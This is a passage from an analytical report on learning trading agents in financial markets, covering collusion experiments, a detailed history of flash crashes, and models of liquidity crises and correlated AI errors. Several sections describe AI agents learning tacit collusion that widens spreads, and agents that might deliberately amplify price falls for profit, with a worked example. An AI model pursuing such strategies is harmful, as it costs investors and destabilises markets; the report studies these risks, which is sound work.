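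The experiments with different learning rates support this view. In the noisy market, the agents captured 0.8 to 0.9 of a perfect cartel's extra profit when both gave the most weight to recent results, and only 0.1 to 0.2 when both gave the least and so learned most accurately. When only one agent learned accurately, it captured 1.2 times its part of that profit, and the other about 0.1. A firm whose rival used a crude algorithm would therefore have a strong reason to improve its own, and if both firms improved, most of the extra profit would disappear.

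Dou and colleagues respond that agents may learn not to improve. In a further experiment, they let the agents choose their own learning rates by trial and error, and the agents tended to settle on crude ones that kept joint profits high. This may be true of agents left to themselves, but trading firms employ people to compare algorithms and replace the worse ones, and they would notice the difference between 0.8 and 1.2.

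The same learning error can also hurt the agents that make it. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, found that Q-learning investors withdrew their money from a simulated fund even when its finances were strong. They trace this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an action after bad experiences with it. These withdrawals are not collusion, so it seems more accurate to treat the noisy-market result as a learning error that happens to be profitable, and to keep the word "collusion" for the quiet market, where each agent's restraint depends on how the other would react.

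Investors lose the same amount from a wider spread, whatever its cause. They may care less about the competitive benchmark than about what they would pay without the algorithms. None of these experiments compares the agents with human market makers, who might charge more.

The cause affects how long the problem will last and what would fix it. If the agents have learned badly, better algorithms or a new competitor with a well-trained agent should narrow the spread. If they are reacting to each other's trades, more capable agents may collude better, as the planning experiment suggests, and a new competitor may learn to join in. Hiding past prices from the agents ended the collusion in the quiet market, but a real exchange could hardly do that without making the market worse for everyone else.

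The cause also affects whether a supervisor could find the problem. Price-trigger collusion should leave bursts of aggressive trading after unusual price movements, although honest traders also trade more after them. Agents that have merely learned to be cautious don't leave this pattern, and their spreads may look like those of a market maker who expects to lose money to better-informed customers. The difference may also matter legally, since courts in competition cases have traditionally looked for communication or intent, and neither kind of agent needs them.

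## What do past flash crashes show about automated trading?

The manipulation and collusion described so far happened in simulated markets. Real markets have also broken down while automated programs were trading in them, most famously in the United States on 6 May 2010. Traders call such an event a flash crash, meaning a very fast, large fall in price that mostly reverses within minutes or hours.

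Past flash crashes show how a market can run out of buyers when programs do much of the trading, and some of the causes don't depend on how those programs got their strategies. The crashes can't show how learning agents behave under stress, because the programs that investigators described in detail followed fixed rules and none of the official investigations discussed below identified a learning agent.

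### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The main official account of the May 2010 flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. Investors were already nervous that day. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that this was largely because of worsening economic news from Europe, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

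The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the bids waiting in its order book were worth about $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion early that morning.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it already owned. The program, an execution algorithm, aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the company, which combined manual trading with algorithms that also factored in price and time, took more than five hours.

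Fast automated traders, often called high-frequency traders, bought many of the first contracts. Other buyers included long-term investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares or funds, which carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the share market.

The fast traders did not intend to hold the contracts for long. By 2:41 they had accumulated about 3,300, and over the next four minutes they sold about 2,000 of them in competition with the algorithm. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes.

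With few other buyers left, the fast traders began to pass contracts among themselves, which the staff report calls a "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7% in those few seconds. By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

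The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level) could move the price by more than a set limit, which was 6 index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price soon began to recover, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the fall.

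The share market took longer to stabilise. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified later that month that share prices had kept falling steeply after the E-mini stopped falling. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after large price moves, and their staff then had to decide whether to carry on. Some firms widened their spreads and others withdrew completely. Brokers that usually filled private investors' orders themselves sent many of those orders to the exchanges, where few bids remained.

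For some shares, the best remaining bid was now a "stub quote", a price as low as one cent that a market maker posted only to meet a duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator later cancelled these trades, but a sale at 55% below the 2:40 price stood, and the seller had to accept the loss.

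### Why high volume did not mean high liquidity

The selling algorithm used recent volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb. This usually works reasonably well, because busy markets tend to have many buyers. On 6 May, much of the volume came from fast traders who bought contracts and sold them again within seconds. These trades raised the volume without passing the contracts to anyone who would keep them.

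A simple model shows how such an algorithm can respond to its own selling. Suppose that other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the original sale. Then

volume this minute = 10,000 + m × 0.09 × volume last minute

If m is 1, volume settles at 10,000 / (1 − 0.09), or about 10,989 contracts a minute, and the algorithm sells about 989 of them. If m is 6, volume settles at 10,000 / (1 − 0.54), or about 21,739, and the algorithm sells about 1,957 a minute, about twice as fast, although nobody new has arrived to hold the contracts. If m is above 1/0.09, or about 11, its sales keep accelerating until the order is complete.

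The number of times a contract changed hands varied in the real market, but the staff report describes the same feedback. As volume rose, the algorithm sold faster, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

The exchange objected to the focus on this one order. It argued that the sales were legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts and less than 9% of the volume while they lasted. These percentages are correct, but they have the same weakness as the algorithm's rule. They measure the sales against total trading, not against the number of contracts that buyers were willing to keep.

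*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) provides a more useful comparison, based on confidential records of which account was on each side of every E-mini trade. Between 2:32 and the pause, traders building up large short positions that day sold 33,944 more contracts than traders building up large long positions bought. Other traders had to hold the difference, and would do so only at a much lower price.

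The timing of the sales supports the exchange's view better. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than 6,000 a minute, while the price was rising. Rapid selling was therefore not enough to make the price collapse, since the same program did little visible damage once buyers had returned.

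### What the fast traders did

The fast traders were obvious suspects because they did so much of the trading and sold heavily in the minutes before the pause. To see whether they behaved differently during the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues first had to identify them among more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that traded regularly on the three days before the crash but kept their holdings small compared with their trading volume. They classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

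The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Both amounts were small compared with an order for 75,000. Long-term sellers sold more than long-term buyers bought, and a third group bought most of the difference. That group probably included arbitrageurs who could sell shares at the same time to offset their risk.

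Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the fast traders responded differently to price changes during the crash by comparing the change in the group's holdings each second with the price changes in that second and the 20 seconds before it. During the fall, only one of the estimated relationships differed significantly from normal, although the market makers' behaviour did change.

This is evidence against the theory that the fast traders' programs suddenly malfunctioned. It is weaker evidence that their behaviour stayed exactly the same, because the fall lasted only 808 seconds and the test could have missed modest changes. The data also cover only completed trades, so they can't show who cancelled the bids that disappeared from the order book.

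High-frequency traders' normal behaviour could still have made the crash worse. On the three days before it, they made 34% of the sales that hit waiting bids. Their share was 55% among the last 100 contracts traded before the best bid fell, but only 15% among the first 100 at the new, lower bid. They often used up the last bids at a price, and the pattern was similar on 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues interpret this as "quote sniping", in which a fast trader accepts a slower trader's out-of-date price before the slower trader can change it.

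On a calm day, sniping costs slower traders a fraction of a cent on each dollar, and new bids soon replace the old ones. During the crash, replacement bids were scarce, so a program could follow the same strategy all day and do much more damage at 2:45 than at noon.

Kirilenko and colleagues changed which conclusions they emphasised as they revised their paper. In their 2011 draft, they concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had worsened it by how they responded to the selling. In their 2014 draft, they wrote that fast traders had contributed to the crash by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. In the abstract of the published version, they say only that fast traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. These statements are compatible, but someone who read only the last might wrongly conclude that fast traders played no part.

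### Whether fragmented markets made it worse

Other researchers put more emphasis on how trading was divided between markets. E-minis trade on a single exchange, whereas US shares trade on many. If one exchange runs out of bids for a share, a seller there may get a very low price even though other exchanges have better bids, especially if the systems that connect the exchanges are slow or switched off.

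Madhavan's study of exchange-traded funds, which Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, found that funds that traded at stub-quote prices during the crash tended to be those whose trading was unusually fragmented. Fragmentation is a plausible explanation for the bizarre prices in the share market, but it can't explain why the E-mini fell, since all E-mini trading was in one order book.

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer an explanation that could cover both. They argue that the link between the E-mini and a large fund that follows the same index may have broken down. Normally, when the E-mini becomes cheaper than the fund, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell the fund until the prices match. If arbitrageurs stop doing this, perhaps because they no longer trust the prices, buyers in the E-mini market have to absorb the selling on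 their own.

Researchers disagree about how the 75,000 contracts reached the market. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately, which would mean that other traders chose to buy its contracts. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its sell orders were market orders, which contradicts Nanex's claim. The other half were limit orders. Some of these may also have traded immediately, because a limit order to sell does so if its price is at or below the best bid.

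In another study, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara looked for signs of trouble before the large order began. They measured how one-sided trading was and found abnormal levels hours before the crash. Market makers tend to lose money when trading is one-sided, so they may have been withdrawing long before 2:32. This agrees with the decline in waiting bids that the staff report describes, and suggests that the order hit an already fragile market.

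### Navinder Sarao's false orders

Almost five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader who had not appeared in the staff report. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. The authorities said he used a program on 6 May that kept several large sell orders in the order book, a few price levels above the best ask. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the orders too, so they were unlikely to trade.

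The CFTC alleged that these orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and at times made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the book. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times before cancelling them. Prosecutors put Sarao's profit for the day at about $879,000. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing.

His orders were false offers to sell, the opposite of the false bids in Wang and Wellman's simulations. For over two hours, his offers could have led traders who read the order book to lower their bids or sell.

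There are good reasons to doubt that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. His program stopped at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. He spoofed on many other days without a crash. His false orders also did not require anyone to buy, while the selling algorithm had already sold thousands of real contracts. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, who studied the exchange's full record of orders, judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing could have caused the crash.

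Sarao's guilty plea established that he had spoofed, but prosecutors did not have to prove that he caused the crash. Most plausibly, he slightly weakened a market that was already short of buyers. The large sale then needed more buyers than the market had, and fast traders and broken links between markets made the fall worse. Before anyone publicly accused Sarao, Chilton had written that there was "no one culprit", and the later evidence mostly supports him.

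Both the selling algorithm and Sarao's program followed fixed rules. Learning is harder to rule out for the fast traders' programs, because Kirilenko and colleagues classified accounts by their trades and did not examine the programs' code. Neither their study nor the staff report identifies a learning agent.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup: when the order is a mistake

The selling algorithm in 2010 followed its user's instructions, but on 1 August 2012 programs at Knight Capital, a large US broker and market maker, traded in a way that nobody at the firm wanted.

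According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm had installed new trading code on only seven of its eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had previously activated a function Knight had stopped using years earlier but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting activated that old function again. The function sent small orders to fill a larger one, but after an earlier change to the code it could no longer detect when the larger order was complete, so it kept sending them.

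Knight received 212 customer orders that activated the fault. In about 45 minutes, its system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or around 19,000 trades for each customer order. The firm lost over $460 million. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Staff had received 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because the firm had not designed them as alerts. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them behave like the eighth. The losses grew because the program had no working limit and nobody switched it off. It was not a learning agent, and it did not pursue profit or respond to other traders.

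British regulators found that on 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million in the field for the number of units. This created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it but passed the other $189 billion to an execution algorithm, which divided it into smaller orders for sale over the rest of the day.

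The trader cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken total. These sales contributed to a brief, sharp fall in several European markets, where trading was thin because of a British public holiday. The system had shown the trader 711 warning messages in a single pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible, and let the trader dismiss them all without reading them.

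The algorithm was conventional, and it limited the damage by selling gradually. The case shows that a program can correctly execute a mistaken instruction, and that a warning offers little protection if staff can easily click past it.

### Treasuries in 2014: no large order and no obvious error

A market can also move violently without a faulty order. Within 12 minutes on the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on 10-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose back. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so this was a flash rally followed by a reversal. It happened in one of the world's most liquid markets, without any news that could explain it.

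Staff from five US authorities investigated and found no single cause. A disappointing report on retail sales had come out an hour before the rally, and many investors had been rushing to close bets that yields would rise. The number of orders waiting in the book was already falling when the rally began. Fast trading firms did more than half of the trading during the event. They kept quoting prices but offered smaller quantities, while banks widened their spreads and at times stopped offering bonds for sale.

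Each of these decisions was a sensible way for a firm to protect itself, but together they allowed ordinary purchases to move the price a long way. The investigation did not identify a learning agent, and its explanation does not depend on one.

### Shares in 2015 and sterling in 2016: when one market loses sight of another

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, many US exchange-traded funds briefly traded far below the value of the shares they owned. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter, while the index fell by about 5%.

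Arbitrageurs normally prevent this by buying the cheap fund and selling the shares it holds, but they need to know what those shares are worth. Some of the shares had not yet opened that morning, and others were subject to automatic pauses introduced after 2010. SEC staff counted 1,278 such pauses in 471 shares and funds. When arbitrageurs couldn't price a fund or hedge their purchases, they stopped buying, so their purchases no longer supported the fund's price. The SEC's analysis did not identify a learning agent.

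A similar problem affected the pound soon after midnight in London on 7 October 2016. The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar and recovered most of that within minutes. A group of central banks investigated through the Bank for International Settlements and concluded that several factors had combined, including the time of day, when few experienced currency traders were at work, and selling by firms that had to hedge option contracts as the pound fell.

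A pause in sterling futures then seems to have made the crash worse. Some programs based their currency quotes on the futures price and stopped quoting when it disappeared. The 2016 pause protected the futures market but disrupted trading elsewhere, whereas a five-second pause in the E-mini in 2010 had given buyers time to return. The central banks did not identify a learning agent here either.

### Crypto liquidations in October 2025

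The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 is the most recent of these episodes and has the weakest public evidence. It followed President Trump's threat of large new tariffs on China. Bitcoinist's *US SEC Allegedly Investigating Binance Over October 10 Liquidation Event* reports that bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to $104,000, or nearly 15%, and that exchanges closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions belonging to some 1.6 million traders. Exchanges closed about $3.21 billion of these positions in a single minute.

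Exchanges close such positions automatically so that traders can repay what they owe. Suppose a trader puts up $100 and borrows $900 to buy $1,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the $100, so the exchange sells the bitcoin shortly before that point. The sale lowers the price slightly, which may bring another trader's position to its limit, and so on. The $19 billion is the size of the positions that exchanges closed, and traders' losses were smaller.

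A trader who bought bitcoin at the top with leverage of about seven would have lost everything. With leverage of five, the median that Barton and colleagues found among language-model agents, the trader would have narrowly survived the fall. Many smaller cryptocurrencies fell much further than bitcoin.

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, blamed wider economic events and denied responsibility, but paid customers about $283 million in compensation. Its former chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, later put the total at about $600 million. Cathie Wood, head of the investment firm Ark Invest, said a software fault at Binance had triggered the crash. Bitcoinist also mentions an unconfirmed rumour of an SEC investigation.

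Without an official reconstruction like the one for 2010, it is impossible to say how much of the fall came from the tariff news, the automatic sales or problems at Binance. The automatic sales followed fixed rules. There is no public evidence that learning agents or language-model agents played a significant part, but nobody has published the account-level records that could rule this out.

The official 2026 assessments discussed earlier do not describe a comparable flash crash that year, but none was meant to be a complete list of market disturbances.

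### Which lessons apply to learning agents

The 2010 crash shows most directly that a program can do serious damage if its goal leaves out something important. The selling algorithm targeted a share of trading volume without regard to price. A learning agent trained to execute orders would usually have a reward that depends on price. The reward that Cheridito and Weiss used in 2025, for example, falls when the agent sells at lower prices, so an agent trained on it should learn to slow down if its own sales are pushing the price down. In this respect, a well-trained agent might have been safer than the mutual fund company's program.

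This advantage depends on the agent's training data. A US share market is open for about 98,000 minutes a year, and the fall in the E-mini lasted about 13. A typical year of data might contain no period when volume is high but buyers have gone. An agent trained on it could easily learn that high volume makes it safe to sell quickly, the assumption that failed in 2010.

Learning agents are likely to limit their holdings, just as the fast traders did. Those traders stopped buying at about 4,000 contracts because they did not want to carry more risk. A market-making agent whose reward penalises inventory has the same incentive. Better learning doesn't remove this limit, and it may help the agent recognise sooner when to stop buying.

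Accidents like those at Knight and Citigroup could happen with learning agents in almost the same way, because these agents also depend on ordinary software and on people who enter instructions. Even an agent with an excellent strategy could receive an order 7,000 times too large or run on a server with the wrong code.

Past crashes are a much poorer guide to how often learning agents would cause trouble. A handful of episodes over 15 years is too few to estimate reliably how often even conventional programs do so. Investigators also chose these episodes because something dramatic had happened, which leaves out the many days when automated traders absorbed a large order without difficulty.

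Fixed programs also don't change in response to a crash unless somebody rewrites them. If a learning agent happened to profit from a sudden fall, further training could make it more likely to repeat what it had done. Nothing in the record from 2010 to 2025 tests this.

Investigators of past episodes could often point to a specific instruction, such as the 9% rule in the fund company's algorithm or the reused setting on one server that led to Knight's losses. In a crash involving a learning agent, the agent might have sold because of small adjustments to thousands of numbers during training. To find out what made it sell, investigators would have to rerun it under many slightly different market conditions, which they could do only if the firm had kept a copy of the agent as it was that day.

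## Can learning agents start or deepen a liquidity crisis?

A liquidity crisis begins when many people want to sell and few will buy near the last price. Learning agents could deepen one by withdrawing their bids, by misjudging prices unlike any in their training, or by all selling at once. The case that they would start a crisis in a calm market is weaker, though an agent that profits from falling prices might learn to enlarge a small fall. All the direct evidence comes from theory and simulation.

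### Market makers that stop quoting

A market-making agent can always earn zero by staying out of the market. Cheridito and Weiss's 2026 design lets the agent keep lots out of the market, so the agent should quote only while it expects to earn more than the penalty for holding inventory.

Suppose an agent buys at $99.99, sells at $100.01, and pays a penalty of 0.01 cents for each second it holds a share. In a calm market it finds a buyer within 10 seconds, so the penalty is at most 0.1 cents and it keeps at least 1.9 cents of the 2-cent spread. When nearly everyone is selling, it may have to hold the share for five minutes. The penalty is then 3 cents, and the agent loses a cent even if the price hasn't moved. It can avoid the loss by widening its spread to more than 3 cents or leaving the market.

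An agent that is penalised for holding inventory has a reason to withdraw when sellers arrive faster than buyers, because inventory stays on its books for longer and the price will probably fall in the meantime. This is true even if the penalty rate stays the same, so the designer doesn't have to build in an aversion to volatility. Some designs penalise the variance of profits instead. Doubling the volatility then quadruples the penalty on the same inventory, which gives the agent a reason to withdraw even when buyers and sellers are balanced.

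Leaving a falling market is usually lawful. Traders may generally cancel orders they no longer want filled. Some market makers accept a duty to quote, but that duty doesn't guarantee a useful price, as the one-cent stub quotes of May 2010 showed. So even if a designer subtracted the expected fine for every possible offence from the agent's reward, the agent might still leave.

Leaving can cost others much more than it saves the agent. In the example, the agent saves a cent a share, or $10 on 1,000 shares, and its reward includes only that $10. If its absence forces someone to sell those shares 50 cents lower, the seller loses $500. The buyer gains much of that, but the lower price may also force other investors to sell, and nobody gains from the disruption itself.

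Other traders also withdraw liquidity under stress. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites research by Brogaard and colleagues that found high-frequency traders supply less liquidity when volatility is high, and banks at times stopped offering bonds for sale during the Treasury rally of 2014. But a human dealer may sometimes keep quoting in bad conditions to retain a customer. An agent has no reason to do so unless its reward includes the value of that customer's future business.

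### Conditions the agent never saw

An agent learns little about situations that were absent from its training data. For example, if a Q-learning agent never encountered a spread wider than 10 cents in training, the entries in its table for wider spreads still have their starting values, and its choice at those spreads is arbitrary.

A neural network will produce a confident-looking action for any input, even one unlike its training data. Suppose prices in the training data never fell more than 3% and usually recovered part of the fall, and the agent learned to buy 100 shares for every 1% drop. When the price falls 12%, the network may extend the pattern and buy 1,200 shares, or it may do something unrelated to anything it learned. Buying would help sellers at first. But if the price kept falling, the agent might reach a loss limit and have to sell all 1,200 shares into a worse market.

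In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed an algorithm that trades on its estimate of an asset's fair value. According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, flaws in training could make such an algorithm volatile or unpredictable, and a sudden change in its environment could make it fail. Making it both predictable and adaptable would usually take extensive training.

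More data may not solve this if other agents have influenced the data. Meng and Chen describe systems that train repeatedly on prices their own earlier predictions have moved. If many systems forecast a rise and buy, the price goes up and the forecast looks correct, even when nothing about the company has improved. They call this a "competence illusion". An agent could seem to predict the market very well just before the buying stops.

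The danger to the market comes from agents making the same mistake. One agent's mistake mainly hurts its owner. If a thousand agents make unrelated mistakes, some will buy while others sell, and much of the effect will cancel out.

### Many agents with the same error

Meng and Chen represent the estimate that each AI trader makes of an asset's value as

estimate = true value + ρ × shared error + √(1 − ρ²) × private error

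The AI traders share an error, perhaps because they use the same training data. The parameter ρ measures how much this shared error matters, from 0 (the traders' errors are independent) to 1 (they all make the same error).

Suppose both kinds of error are typically $1, and 100 traders each estimate the asset's value. If their errors are independent, the average estimate is typically off by only 10 cents. If ρ is 0.6, Meng and Chen's figure, the average is typically off by about 61 cents, and adding more traders hardly reduces it. When the shared error is negative, most traders will think the asset is overpriced and want to sell.

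People also share information and make similar mistakes, but they differ in what they notice and how they interpret it. At an event described in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, a speaker, apparently Hall, called this a "natural diversity" that comes from human limits. An AI with fewer limits might see all the relevant information and process it much as its rivals do, making it more likely that everyone moves in the same direction.

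This argument seems right about agents that have converged on one good method, but greater capability doesn't always make agents trade the same way, because they may still have different holdings, time horizons and rewards. For example, a pension fund's agent might buy the shares that a market maker's agent needs to sell quickly.

Dependence on the same supplier is a more concrete concern. Every account on Barton and colleagues' cryptocurrency platform used the same language model. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a working group on concentration risk was examining how reliance on a few AI providers limits what firms can see of a model's design, performance changes and update schedule. If a provider updated its model overnight, agents at many firms could become more inclined to sell on the same morning, and the firms might not know why.

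Meng and Chen also illustrate correlated algorithmic responses with the American taxi company Lyft, whose shares rose 67% almost instantly in after-hours trading because of a typographical error. The example shows how quickly traders can act on one written error, but it isn't evidence about learning agents, since programs with fixed rules can also read a number in a headline.

### How selling leads to more selling

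When agents sell together, the price falls, and the fall may give them or others a new reason to sell. Suppose each dollar of selling leads to a further r dollars of selling. An initial sale of 1 then produces a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is at least 0 and below 1. The result is the amplification multiplier. It rises slowly at first and then very quickly.

| r | Multiplier | Total after an initial sale of $100 million | Rounds needed to reach 90% of the total |
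|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | $125 million | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $200 million | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | $500 million | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $1,000 million | 22 |

The number of rounds includes the initial sale. Strong amplification takes more rounds, which gives people some time to react if each round lasts an hour, but 11 rounds take at most 11 seconds if agents respond within a second. At r = 1 or above, the sum grows without limit, and selling continues until the sellers run out of assets or something else changes.

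The multiplier also shows why selling by other agents does more damage when market makers withdraw. Suppose a sale of $100 million lowers the price by 0.5%, and each 1% fall prompts $80 million of further sales. Then r = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, total sales are about $167 million, and the price falls by about 0.8%. Now suppose market makers withdraw enough bids that the same sale lowers the price by 1%, while the other agents respond to each fall as before. Then r doubles to 0.8, total sales triple to $500 million, and the price falls by 5%, six times as far as before.

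Buyers can reverse this. If other agents buy $40 million after each 1% fall, net selling per 1% fall drops from $80 million to $40 million, and r returns to 0.4 even in the thinner market. Because r depends on the net response of everyone who trades, counting the agents that sell in a crisis would not be enough to estimate it.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats r as fixed. In a real price fall, r may rise as market makers leave, then drop sharply when long-term investors decide the asset is cheap.

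### Could an agent make the fall worse on purpose?

An agent that learns how others respond to selling might exploit those responses. In the thinner market, $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1% and r is 0.8. If an agent sells $10 million of borrowed shares there, its sales push the price down 0.1%, and other traders' reactions extend the fall to 0.5%. If it can buy the shares back before anyone responds to its purchases, it will have sold at an average of 0.05% below the starting price and bought at an average of 0.45% below, for a profit of about $40,000.

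In 2024, Hall warned that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (Milliken, 2024, *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*). He thought it viable for investment firms to develop "deep trading agents", which operate semi-autonomously and which their human traders only partly understand.

The most direct way a learning agent could turn a small disturbance into a crisis is by selling to make other traders sell, then buying back at a lower price. The planning agents in Dou's experiments, which together pushed prices past an asset's value, behaved somewhat like this. But the strategy only works if other traders reliably sell after a fall. If long-term investors buy instead, the agent has to repurchase the shares for about what it sold them for, and it loses the spread. The agent would also need a lot of experience to learn how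 other traders respond, because this selling appears mainly in stressed markets, which are rare.

### A model that links amplification to AI adoption

How large might r be? Meng and Chen published one theoretical proposal in April 2026. They write

r = φ × ρ × β / λ′

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the weight of the shared error, β is the strength of the feedback from AI predictions through prices to the values being predicted, and λ′ is the price impact of orders. They estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35. The multiplier is then between 1.18 and 1.54, so extreme losses would be 18% to 54% larger than without the feedback.

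If β is zero, r is zero no matter how similar the traders are. Shared errors then make prices more volatile but don't set off further rounds. The model also includes career pressure on fund managers, who may not want to be the only ones ignoring AI. A gradual increase in that pressure can cause a sudden jump in adoption. Meng and Chen argue that the jump would be hard to reverse because people's judgement would meanwhile deteriorate from disuse.

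Meng and Chen say that AI adoption erodes market depth, but in their equations it makes the market deeper. A market maker can partly predict the correlated orders of AI traders, so price impact, which they define as the inverse of depth, falls as adoption rises. Even so, r rises because price impact is in its denominator. This is the opposite of the mechanism in the earlier example, where r rose because sales moved the price further. The model therefore does not support the fear that market makers will withdraw.

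The estimates are also indirect. Meng and Chen used quarterly reports of US institutions' holdings from 2013 to 2024, covering 10,957 managers, and inferred the 70% adoption figure from how investors' similarity changed over time. Investors can become more alike for other reasons, such as the popularity of a few large technology shares. Meng and Chen accept that a direct causal estimate of β would require an outside shock to AI predictions. The product of their central estimates of φ, ρ and β is only about 0.12, so the range for r depends heavily on the price impact they divide it by.

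Meng and Chen did test one distinctive prediction. If AI users share the same errors in both calm and stressed markets, the spread of returns among them should be about the same in both. The ratio of the stressed spread to the calm one was 1.08 for AI users, statistically indistinguishable from 1, and 1.41 for other investors. This fits the theory, but the data contain few crises, as they note, and quarterly holdings can't show what happened during a fall that lasted 13 minutes.

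### Q-learning investors in a run on a fund

The best experimental evidence comes from *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), in which Q-learning and language-model investors in a mutual fund faced the same choice between redeeming a share now at its current value and staying until the fund's investment pays off.

Redemptions are costly to those who stay because the fund has to sell assets at a discount. If N investors own the fund, W of them redeem, and the fund must sell 1 + λ dollars of assets to raise one dollar, each remaining share pays

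(N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W) × R₁ × R × θ

Here R₁ is the current value of a share, θ is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1, and R turns that strength into a return.

Suppose 100 investors each own one share worth $1, 50 of them are free to redeem, λ is 0.25 and R is 2. If θ is 0.6 and nobody redeems, staying pays $1.20. If 49 others redeem, the fund has to sell $61.25 of assets. That leaves $38.75 for the remaining 51 shares, so at the same rate of return staying pays about 91 cents. An investor should therefore stay if the others stay and redeem if they redeem. Whatever the others do, redeeming is better if θ is below 0.5 and staying is better if θ is above about 0.66.

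Anand and colleagues varied whether the investment could default, keeping the average return unchanged, and whether investors knew θ or had only a noisy private estimate of it.

| Situation | Theory | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known θ, no default risk | All redeem when θ is low, all stay when it is high, either is possible in between | Follow the theory at both ends, with a sharp cutoff in between | Follow the theory at both ends, but only some redeem in between |
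| Default risk added | No change | Redeem too much | No change |
| Private estimates of θ | Redeem when the estimate is below a cutoff | Some keep redeeming when they should stay | Close to the theoretical cutoff |

With default risk, the Q-learning investors all redeemed even at some values of θ where in theory this cannot be an equilibrium. The cause is the "hot stove effect" discussed in connection with collusion. Suppose staying pays $1.50 four times in five and nothing the fifth time, an average of $1.20. With a learning rate of 0.1, two defaults in a row reduce an accurate estimate from $1.20 to $1.08 and then to about $0.97. This is less than the certain $1.00 from redeeming, so the agent switches and then rarely stays again, which leaves it few chances to correct its estimate.

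In a run, the mistake also spreads, because each agent that switches to redeeming lowers the payoff from staying, until staying really is worse. Agents that began redeeming after bad luck can therefore end up being right to redeem, given what the other agents are likely to do.

### Why identical language models disagreed

The language-model investors did better with default risk because they reasoned about the average return. In the middle range, where either outcome was possible, investors with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do, so some redeemed and some stayed.

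This weakens the argument that a shared model must produce a stampede. Anand and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign of genuine strategic reasoning rather than a recited textbook answer. Some of it may simply come from the randomness with which language models usually choose words, since a small difference early in an answer can lead to a different conclusion.

But disagreement disappeared when the investors had noisy private estimates of θ. They formed a common belief about what the others would do and redeemed at close to the same threshold, even in a game they played only once. Agents might coordinate in a similar way in a crisis if they all saw roughly the same alarming figure. In this experiment the threshold matched the theoretical recommendation, so coordination wasn't a mistake, but withdrawals still rose above the efficient level as the fund's assets became harder to sell.

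The experiment isolates a run on a fund, but it has no order book or market maker. Its Q-learners also practised the same decision many times, whereas a real fund investor may never have lived through a run.

### Smaller and earlier experiments

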